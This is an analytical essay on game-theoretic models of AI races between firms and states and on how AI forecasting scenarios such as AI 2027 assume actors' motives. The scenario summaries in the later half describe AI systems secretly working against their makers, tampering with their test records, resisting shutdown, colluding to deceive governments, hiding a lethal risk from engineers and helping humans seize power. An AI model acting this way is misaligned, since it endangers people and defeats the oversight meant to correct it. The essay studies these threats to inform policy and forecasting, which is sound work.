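Tan proposes two remedies. One is a liability that only the leader bears, so it does not cancel out. The leader would have to put up capital before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and would forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not disaster followed. A liability of twice D would make the leader wait until deployment benefited the two states together, since each stands to lose D. In the example, that liability is 400 and moves the start of deployment from 12.5 to 112.5.

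Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller sums would still delay deployment, and the rule could guide regulators on survivable disasters. But a state that expects the winner to dominate the world might consider even a very large forfeit worth paying.

The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause that commits the winner to distributing part of its gains. If the follower receives a share s of the value of an aligned AI, the share that closes the suicide region is

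s = (1 − q)D / (I + 2(1 − q)D)

In the example this is 40/90, or 44%, so the two sides would have to divide the gains almost equally. A promise to divide them this way would also have to be credible. A winner powerful enough to dominate its rival might be powerful enough to break the promise, and a selfish winner would do so unless something other than the rival could enforce the deal.

Tan is ambivalent about verification. Early in a race, a leader with proof that its rival is years from deployment can take its time. Near the end, however, a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy might panic and release an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that coming second is less frightening.

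### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when companies interested only in profit would slow down without government intervention. They cite Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing as their starting point. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may occur at any time and end both firms' profits permanently.

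A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does, with α greater than β. If both firms keep to the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms run a risk of disaster that may rise as they pull further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that risk as an effective hazard, λ, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value. With a discount rate r, which measures the firms' impatience, the values per unit of current profit are:

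value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

value of racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. Cancelling r and rearranging gives:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If time is in years, pacing is worth more to a firm that counts only its own profits once racing carries a disaster risk of about 5% a year. Below that, the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger to the firm.

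But a firm controls only its own speed, so it may race even if it prefers mutual pacing. Whether it races depends on a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example. The table shows what can happen when the firms start level with each other on the threshold. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
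| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of the situation is not |

The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β because firms that slow down together each lose some growth but also avoid some of the damage their rival's progress would have done. A firm that slows down alone gets no such compensation, so it will do so only if the danger is greater. Between the cutoffs, a firm's choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to slow down too. At a hazard of 0.10 and a discount rate of 0.2, pacing is worth 6.7 and racing 5, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. If rivals did each other no commercial harm, β would be 0 and there would be no gap between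 the cutoffs.

Greater danger therefore favours restraint in this model, as do patience and faster safety research. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.02 and 0.06. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster, and note that firms that also cared about the harm to others would find pacing easier.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, permanent pacing fails whatever strategies the firms use, because either firm could do better by racing. To rule out every other kind of restraint, Fudenberg and Koh also need r + λ to exceed (α² + β²) / (α − β). In the example, r + λ would have to exceed 1.3, which implies a discount rate above 125% a year. Few companies are that impatient, so the example leaves room for partial restraint even when the danger is low.

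A leading firm that starts far above the safety threshold may race forever, even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing. It would lose too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up, and the systems it had already built would keep creating risk during the pause. A forecaster who hopes that danger will eventually make firms cautious therefore also needs to estimate how far ahead of safety they will be by then.

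### What rivals can see

In the model so far, each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, developers use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the new capability. A firm that breaks an understanding to slow down can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag, and its rival retaliates too late to cancel the lead.

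Whether pacing can survive a given lag depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. With the figures used above and a constant hazard of 0.06, the maximum is about eight months. At 0.10 it is about four years, because the disaster that racing risks would probably cut short the cheat's extra profits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside body such as METR track their internal models, since this would shorten the lag. A purely selfish firm might therefore invite such monitoring, provided its rival did the same.

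In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had already studied firms that can stop but never restart. The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so". Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both meant what they said, they were describing a stag hunt, but their answers were cheap talk that committed them to nothing.

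In this model, if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability. At that level, a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain, even though both firms are rational and each would want to stop if the other did.

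Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about the rival's character. Each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the other being rational. They study a case in which the firms would prefer to stop together from the start. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. If trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

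Better monitoring can discourage rivals from stopping early. A firm that can quickly detect that its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first, since it can keep going until it has confirmation. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it. A forecast that partial transparency will calm a race needs to account for this possible incentive to wait.

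### States that pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose once between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues let that multiple exceed 1, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had not done.

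There are four possible outcomes. Both states race if they think losing would be much worse than a catastrophe, and both pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. If their view of the harm falls between these levels, they face a trust game, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to. In what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", the state in front pauses and the one behind tries to overtake it.

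Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states. Uncertainty here means doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and with what capability.

| Advantage of winning | Uncertainty | A state pauses if its rival pauses when catastrophe costs at least | A state pauses even if its rival races when catastrophe costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (1) | Low (0.1) | 1.6 times a safe win | 8.9 times |
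| Winner takes all (1) | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Smaller advantage (0.7) | Low (0.1) | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

In the first row, a state that thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good needs to be about 79% sure that its rival will hold back before it will pause. If it thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad, 31% is enough. These states are no more cooperative than Tan's, but they can hope that the rival will hold back.

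When one state has a large lead, however, the forecaster should worry about the one that is behind. If uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, a state with a 95% chance of winning when both race or both pause does best to pause, regardless of what its rival does. The state that is behind still races unless it thinks a catastrophe would be about four times as bad as a safe win would be good.

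Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite public letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. That evidence shows rising concern, but the model depends on how large the harm is relative to the prize, and governments may also be coming to value the prize more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

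In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related argument without formally modeling the race. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, which form a prisoner's dilemma, and revise them in three steps.

| | Both restrain (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None suffices |
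| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None suffices |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The dangers go beyond misalignment. For example, AI that could find nuclear submarines might make a first strike more tempting. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability.

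Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would let the winner of the race dominate everyone else. A rival might steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and an AI that improved itself very quickly might escape the control of the state that built it, in which case that state would have gained nothing by winning.

They stress that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the 33% is illustrative. Even so, the table shows that counting the dangers and doubting the prize make a state at most indifferent between racing and restraint, and only if it is certain that its rival will hold back. The case for restraint depends on a further assumption, that cooperation is worth more than the absence of a race, for instance because the states work together on safety. Restraint then becomes attractive at a realistic level of trust. A reader who doubts that such cooperation would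 achieve much should find restraint less attractive than the final row suggests.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that one state's restraint makes the other's more likely. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. Their second point changes the calculation, because the trust threshold holds only if the rival's choice does not depend on one's own. In the first example, with payoffs of 10, 8, 2 and −4, suppose the rival restrains with probability 60% if it sees restraint and 20% if it sees racing. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, and racing has one of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. Restraint is the better choice even though 60% is below the 75% threshold. By the same reasoning, a state that announces a race may lead its rival to race when it would otherwise have shown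 restraint.

### Which premises decide the answer

All of these models assume self-interested players, so the disagreement between them comes from other premises.

| Model | The prize | Can players reverse course? | What players know about each other | Effect of a worse danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Winner takes nearly everything | No, one deployment ends the game | Each expects the other to deploy | None on timing, and faster deployment by a player who thinks itself safer |
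| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Profits that depend on both firms' progress | Yes, at any moment | Capabilities, at once or after a lag | More pacing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Profits that depend on both firms' progress | No, stopping is final | Whether the rival has stopped, at once or after a delay | An earlier limit on capability if stops are visible |
| Roussel and colleagues | Anything from no advantage to winner takes all | No, each state chooses once | Each other's incentives, but not the choice | More pausing |

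When the winner takes everything, coming second is so bad that even a small suspicion can start a race. Roussel and colleagues find that a moratorium is possible even then, so Tan's pessimism also depends on assuming that the rival will deploy.

That premise is stronger if deployment is irreversible, because nobody can punish a single release that has already settled who rules the world. Firms that compete over many years can respond to each other, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of racing forever after any breach can keep both at the safety threshold. Forecasters have more reason to use their model if they expect AI to improve gradually over several years, and more reason to use Tan's if they expect a sudden jump to a decisive advantage.

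Whether players race also depends on what transparency reveals about their rivals. Learning that a rival has slowed down makes it safer for a player to do the same, but learning that a rival is about to win may provoke a last-minute sprint, as in Tan's model. An inspection regime that reveals both could help at one stage of a race and do harm at another.

### What the models leave out

None of these models combines companies and states in one game. American developers compete with each other while their government competes with China, so a pause that benefits the government may not benefit a company with a domestic rival. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US administration also wants to win the next election, which may lead it to make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

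The models also assume that players know the probability of misalignment or how the hazard rises, but real developers disagree about both and might face an AI that hides its goals. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.03 when it is 0.10 will race as if it were in the low-risk region of Fudenberg and Koh's table, even if it acts in good faith. Nobody has measured the hazard, α or β for the AI industry, so forecasters cannot yet use the models to determine which region today's companies are in.

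Another simplification is that the models of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh take the pace of safety research as given, although companies decide how much to spend on it and may need more capable AI systems to do it well. The models therefore omit a drawback of slowing down if working at the frontier speeds up safety research, and they understate the harm of racing if racing diverts staff and computing power from safety.

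Nearly every player in these models is self-interested in the same way. The closest to an exception is the crazy type in *Racing to Ruin*, which never stops. No player is a patient adversary, whose restraint would mislead a rival using that restraint to estimate p.

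## What scenario writers have companies and governments do

A race model describes each player only by its payoffs, but a scenario writer has to decide what a particular company or president does in a particular month, and why. Each decision assumes a motive, and a reader can ask whether the story would end the same way with a different motive.

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which follows a fictional American company to either extinction or a kind of utopia by 2030. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and finished the disastrous ending before adding a more hopeful one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, since vague claims are more likely to be true than specific ones. A plot with eight choices,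 each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only a 17% chance of happening in full, so it is more useful for finding which choices the ending depends on than for predicting what will happen.

### Theft, secrecy and a leak

In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain leads the American industry, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is about six months behind. China has around 12% of the world's computing power for AI. In mid-2026 its leaders begin to nationalise AI research, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal the weights of an OpenBrain model. The agencies expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would then tighten its security. They debate whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2.

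AI 2027 portrays China as a self-interested state. China steals Agent-2 because it is losing, and it times the theft to gain the most from it. A cooperative China would not have stolen the model, and the rest of the plot would have been different. With Agent-2's help, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain by the autumn, and this narrow gap becomes the main argument against pausing. If the gap had stayed at six months, OpenBrain could have paused for a whole season and still been ahead.

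OpenBrain's self-interest makes the theft easier, because its security staff mostly cannot impose measures that would slow research. The president listens to advisers from the technology industry and decides not to nationalise the company. The president adds security requirements to its defence contract, but these come too late.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questions this step. MIRI is a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, but the review gives only the reviewer's own views. The reviewer expects China to be content to follow slightly behind, and to prefer stealing ideas for better algorithms over using up its spies to steal a model's weights. So even a state with no scruples might not steal the weights.

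The secrecy begins a month before the theft, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and the company decides not to release it. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this decision as made "responsibly", in quotation marks, because OpenBrain mainly wants to use the model for its own research. About 200 employees, 50 officials and several Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain briefs the White House because only the executive branch could stop it, and might find out anyway. The company has also promised to share its models with Britain's AI testing institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so it doesn't tell the institute about Agent-2.

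A cooperative company with the same worries would also have kept Agent-2 off the market, so that decision reveals little about OpenBrain's motives. Its treatment of the British institute reveals much more, because a cooperative company would have shown the model to outside testers however the promise was worded. A warning from them could have reached the public nine months before the leak.

Self-interest might also lead companies to be open. The MIRI reviewer expects companies to keep publishing their models because they need to attract investors and talented staff. On that view, the public would know roughly what the best systems can do, even if the companies were as selfish as OpenBrain.

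By September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and secretly works against its makers. OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence of this and asks for a pause. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. OpenBrain has already dismissed or sidelined some staff who sympathised with AI safety, for fear that they would become whistleblowers, so a self-interested employee would probably have kept quiet. The leak is the clearest cooperative act in the story, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain it.

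Without the leak, Congress would not have issued subpoenas and voters would not have heard of Agent-4. The White House might still have acted, because it was already alarmed by the speed of progress and worried about OpenBrain's growing power. To weaken the United States, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify the backlash, which adds to the pressure for caution and helps the safety team.

### Two votes

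The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask it to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that would let the company continue at almost full speed. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the other, two members vote differently, so the committee decides 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives.

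Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the committee's vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. Even a completely selfish member who believed the memo would vote the same way, since a hostile AI would kill committee members too. In the other ending, the leaders convince themselves far too easily that a few quick fixes have worked. The vote therefore depends on what the members believe, although people who profit from continuing will find it easier to believe that continuing is safe.

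After the vote to race, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4. Soon China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, because he fears American power and his own experts have frightened him about misalignment. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and the president agrees. China's motives are the same when it steals in February and when it seeks a treaty in November. It is losing both times, but by November it has little hope of catching up.

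A cooperative president would have opened negotiations, and so would a selfish one who believed that Agent-5 was dangerous. Instead, the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a sham peace in 2029 and replace themselves with a joint successor. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, a result that no human in this ending wants.

The slowdown ending involves less cooperation than its name suggests. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to shut down the most advanced AI projects at five rival companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders agree because they get a place in the merged project. When an AI adviser sets out the options for dealing with China, the president chooses the strategy "We win, they lose" over a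 compromise.

China's leaders suspect that their own AI is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so out of wishful thinking they choose an alignment method that won't delay them much. Their AI later betrays them in a secret bargain with the American one. The two countries sign a treaty, which the AIs design and enforce. Around 2030, protests and a bloodless coup, which the AIs have planned for years, bring down the Chinese government, and the United States ends up controlling a world government.

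In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee could also have seized power for itself, and some of its members fantasise about ruling the world. Some of those who could try have scruples, while others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The safety team has switched to models whose reasoning humans can read, which makes it harder to hide an AI's secret loyalty to one person. Fear and technical obstacles therefore restrain the members who lack good faith.

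That restraint may not last. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say the committee might later give up its power or keep it indefinitely, and that both are plausible. They say the ending depends on luck, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles", among other things, and they do not recommend it as a plan.

### Whether leaders could coordinate

The MIRI reviewer calls the race ending the only realistic path in *AI 2027* and thinks the other ending relies on wildly optimistic miracles. The reviewer argues that national leaders are used to managing people, so they would respond to a misaligned AI by asking for better oversight when they needed a fundamentally different kind of AI. A country that went back to a weaker model would also lose its lead, and if the United States and China both paused, developers who opposed the pause would move elsewhere. The reviewer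 also expects the two countries to cheat on any deal by continuing research in secret.

Only the last objection depends on bad faith between states. A sincere leader could still misunderstand the danger, and two sincere governments could still lose developers to a third country. The reviewer concludes that only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. But the reviewer is comparing only the two endings in the story, and also says that AI may not transform the world for decades, in which case humanity would have much better odds.

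Another worry is that a story about a race with China could help start one. The MIRI reviewer accepts that people must not assume racing is inevitable, but thinks forecasters should tell the truth. The reviewer also thinks a shared understanding of why racing is a bad strategy could help stop it.

The stag hunt from the previous section shows how both sides of this argument could be right. In its first example, each rival needs to be 75% sure that the other will hold back. A story that reduces their confidence from 80% to 70% will make both of them race. But they will still hold back if the story also persuades them that racing is sufficiently more dangerous than they thought. For example, if the payoff for racing alone falls from 8 to 4, the payoff when both race falls from 2 to −2, and the payoff for holding back alone falls from −4 to −6, they only need to be 40% sure. The race ending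 of *AI 2027* probably makes racing seem more dangerous to readers who believe it. The slowdown ending may not, at least in Beijing, because a Chinese official would notice that his government falls even when the Americans choose caution.

### Defenders with strong AI of their own

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that in the scenario's race ending the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the same story cures cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he says, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

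Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of four, promptly warning infected people by a factor of three, and modestly boosting immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading. An AI that already held a powerful position might not attack if the attack could partly fail, though Buterin does not claim that humans would win a war fought with biological weapons.

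In *AI 2027*, humanity's survival depends on the most powerful developer and the government that oversees it. Buterin would prefer many cities, countries and individuals to protect themselves with technology that no single actor controls. Humanity would then have to trust them only to look after their own interests. Buterin therefore thinks it is dangerous for a well-meaning person to help one company win, or for American laboratories to race to beat China. His plan depends on local authorities that the leading AI has not taken over, computer systems it cannot break into all at once, and people it has not convinced that defences are unnecessary.

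Kokotajlo (2025) replied to the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the defenders' AIs would be as untrustworthy as the attacker. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one had an aligned AI. But he expects that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months.

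Tom Davidson, a researcher who took part in the discussion, thought even a six-month delay might not matter, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. He also suggested that OpenBrain's employees, who don't want to die, could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and compare the list with one from human experts. If the AI left out a good idea, that would be some evidence that it was misaligned.

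Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to OpenAI. If its leaders cared a great deal about preventing a concentration of power, he argued, they would spend some of the company's resources on designing better corporate governance and lobbying to make it compulsory. They don't, but few people treat this as proof of bad intent, because there is no strong consensus that the company ought to do it. A hostile AI could likewise carry out many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, objected that OpenAI would respond if the government and most of civil society demanded a change, and that an AI would likewise respond to a united staff. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had imagined a case where the leaders trusted the AI and only a few employees were suspicious.

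The exchange shows how hard it is to infer motive from what an actor failed to do. Unless observers agree beforehand on what an honest actor would do, a dishonest one can always say it had different priorities.

### Several companies and a more competent government

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but changes some of its assumptions. OpenBrain leads two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month. Agent-4 resists being shut down. Alignment is slightly easier, AI is more persuasive, and the US government responds somewhat more competently.

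Competition makes these companies less secretive than OpenBrain was. They need money to keep building data centres, so they rush powerful models to market. One of NeuroMorph's models updates a hospital network's drug-dispensing software and removes a safety check to make it run faster. The model knows that this could cause an overdose but does not tell the engineers, and four patients die.

NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. Congress requires developers to give the Department of Energy their models' weights for national security tests. Elaris's customers value reliability, so it waits to adopt a technique that would make its model's reasoning unreadable until it has found a way to keep the model honest. NeuroMorph acts after a public disaster and Elaris is protecting its reputation, so none of this requires unusual virtue.

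After a leak like the one in *AI 2027*, the president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but the White House shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. These officials may care no more about humanity than the committee in the race ending did, but they act on a probability, while the committee waited for proof.

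The shutdown goes wrong abroad because other states assume bad faith. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with China's main AI. That AI encourages Chinese experts to think Washington stopped Agent-4 because it would not serve American ambitions. Chinese leaders readily accept this because they already believe the United States wants to dominate the world. Even so, they soon freeze their own copy as a precaution. Agent-4 then publishes its weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them they are right not to trust it fully but should trust the United States even less.

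Washington tries to win over other governments by offering 15% of its AI computing power to countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres, and by opening its own data centres to inspection. More than a dozen governments, including India, Brazil and Russia, still refuse and use Agent-4. Their self-interest and distrust of the strongest state are enough to give a hostile AI control of weapons. After an Iranian attack on a data centre, the AIs negotiate a settlement. Humanity survives, but Agent-4 and its Chinese ally get three-quarters of the resources in space.

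It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the more competent government, because several other assumptions change too. The scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project and says this partly explains why Elaris succeeds. Kokotajlo found the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in his war games. He also admitted that Agent-4 gives up too easily in *AI 2027*. One commenter thought that four deaths would be forgotten within days and that it would take about 10,000 to change policy.

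### When the company's own leaders are the danger

In *AI 2027* and its successor, merging the American projects gives the safety researchers more computing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) drops the assumption that the people in charge of a merged project would use it properly. The threat it analyzes is the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military official who uses AI to seize power.

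In the past, coups required soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. Advanced AI could do their work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could help a small group seize power: AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, they could have secret loyalties, or a few people could have access to AI abilities that everyone else lacks. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how an open loyalty could turn into a secret one. If a model's rules require it to obey the chief executive, he can order it to build a successor that is secretly loyal to him, which would probably be legal.

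Centralisation then has a cost that grows with distrust of the people in charge. Suppose that merging the leading projects would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 40% to 30%. For simplicity, suppose also that a coup is possible only if the projects merge and the AI obeys its owners. If the chance of a coup in that case is *c*, the total risk after a merger is

30% + 70% × *c*

The merger reduces the total risk only if *c* is below about 14%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a forecaster can't evaluate a merger from the technical risk alone. Successful alignment also makes this danger worse, because a coup leader needs an AI that follows orders.

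Some safeguards work against both threats. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest training AIs to refuse to help secretly change their successors' goals, and allowing the use of powerful abilities only where many people can watch. A safety team that checks whether a model has hidden goals of its own could also check whether it is secretly loyal to its maker.

### When nobody means any harm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their future without a coup or a scheming AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. A company replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' consent. These changes reinforce each other, since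 wealthy companies can use their money to influence the law.

One actor's good faith does little to help. A company that kept its human staff out of principle would lose customers to rivals that didn't, and a state that did the same might fall behind its neighbours. Only rules that bind all of them would change the outcome. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* includes part of this process. Nearly all government revenue comes from AI companies, and most people live on a basic income or work makeshift jobs, dependent on the goodwill of the few who control the AIs.

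In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor assume that actors have similar motives but reach a much calmer conclusion. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work. In their account, companies are reluctant to hand important tasks to unreliable systems, regulators impose rules on each industry, and defenders use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Society protects itself from malicious users mainly through defences outside the model, such as email filters and secure software.

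These two views differ mainly on whether institutions adapt faster than they lose their reasons to care about people, and actors' motives matter little to that disagreement. Rapid gains in AI capabilities would not by themselves refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since their argument is about how quickly people adopt AI and hand over control to it. But if companies and armies handed over important decisions within a year or two, the same well-meaning regulators would act too late. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, because that would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

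The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, builds its scenarios around the pace of progress and the centralisation of power. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five, from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. CFG says they clarify how assumptions about these two factors lead to different problems for policymakers. The scenarios treat motives as background assumptions. This is reasonable for someone who wants policies that work in many futures, but it leaves out differences in motive that could be decisive. If one company controls the best AI, the outcome depends heavily on whether its leaders report problems honestly, hide them to protect profits, or want to rule.

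### Following every actor's incentives

An October 2025 essay introduced "scenario scrutiny", a way to test a policy by writing a detailed story in which somebody adopts it. At each step, the writer asks what every actor would have an incentive to do next. A proposal may sound convincing in general terms but fail once a company looks for the cheapest way to comply.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain promises to show its models to Britain before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release, as a company that wants to protect its lead will. Britain could respond by extending the agreement to internal use. But OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day and never finishes training it, so the company could claim that it has no final version to hand over. The agreement would have to require tests at fixed intervals, or whenever a model reached a certain level of ability. The American government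 might then object, because it regards Agent-2 as a military advantage and may not want even an ally to examine it.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, with a page on defensive technology, a page on the point where the stories diverge, and up to three pages on what followed. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defenders' tools before Agent-5 can undermine them.

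The method finds gaps in a plan, but the writer's choice of motives affects which gaps it finds. A writer who made every character selfish would probably leave out the whistleblower, and one who made every committee member honest would miss the possibility of a coup. A policy that works only if people have particular motives is fragile, so the tester should rewrite the story with different motives and check whether the policy still works. Motive alone does not determine the outcome, since self-interest leads to extinction in one of the scenarios below and to ordinary economic change in another.

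| Scenario | Main actor | Assumed motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain's leaders and the US president | Self-interest, with wishful thinking about safety | Misaligned AIs kill almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Oversight Committee | Fear and public pressure, with some idealism | Humans keep control, but a few people hold great power |
| Buterin's alternative | Many separate defenders | Self-protection | An AI attack may fail, or never happen |
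| Competing AIs | US government | Self-interest, with more competence | Humanity survives but loses most of space |
| Competing AIs | States that host Agent-4 | Self-interest and distrust of the United States | A hostile AI gains weapons and bargaining power |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Company heads or officials | Adversarial | A small group uses obedient AI to seize power |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Companies, states and consumers | Ordinary self-interest | People lose influence although nobody intends it |
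| *AI as Normal Technology* | Companies and regulators | Self-interest within working institutions | Change takes decades and humans stay in control |
| CFG's five scenarios | Companies and states | Left in the background | Anything from stalled progress to an intelligence explosion |

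## What proposed deals between states take on trust

*AI 2040* is a scenario in which the AI Futures Project tests Plan A, the deal it recommends. The scenario runs from an agreement between the United States and China in 2029 to the arrival of superintelligence in 2040. The project recommends that the deal be adopted and predicts what would follow, so the scenario includes a forecast of how two rival states behave after signing. The three strategies that compete with Plan A differ in what the rival state has to do.

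| Strategy | What the other state has to do | What protects the first state if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, a joint slowdown | Declare its chips, admit inspectors, publish its research and leave its new data centres open to destruction | Monitoring, and the threat to destroy those data centres |
| An agreed halt | Stop large training runs and dangerous research | Chip tracking and inspection |
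| Deterrence by sabotage | Give up any bid for AI dominance because it expects sabotage | Its own spies, hackers and missiles |
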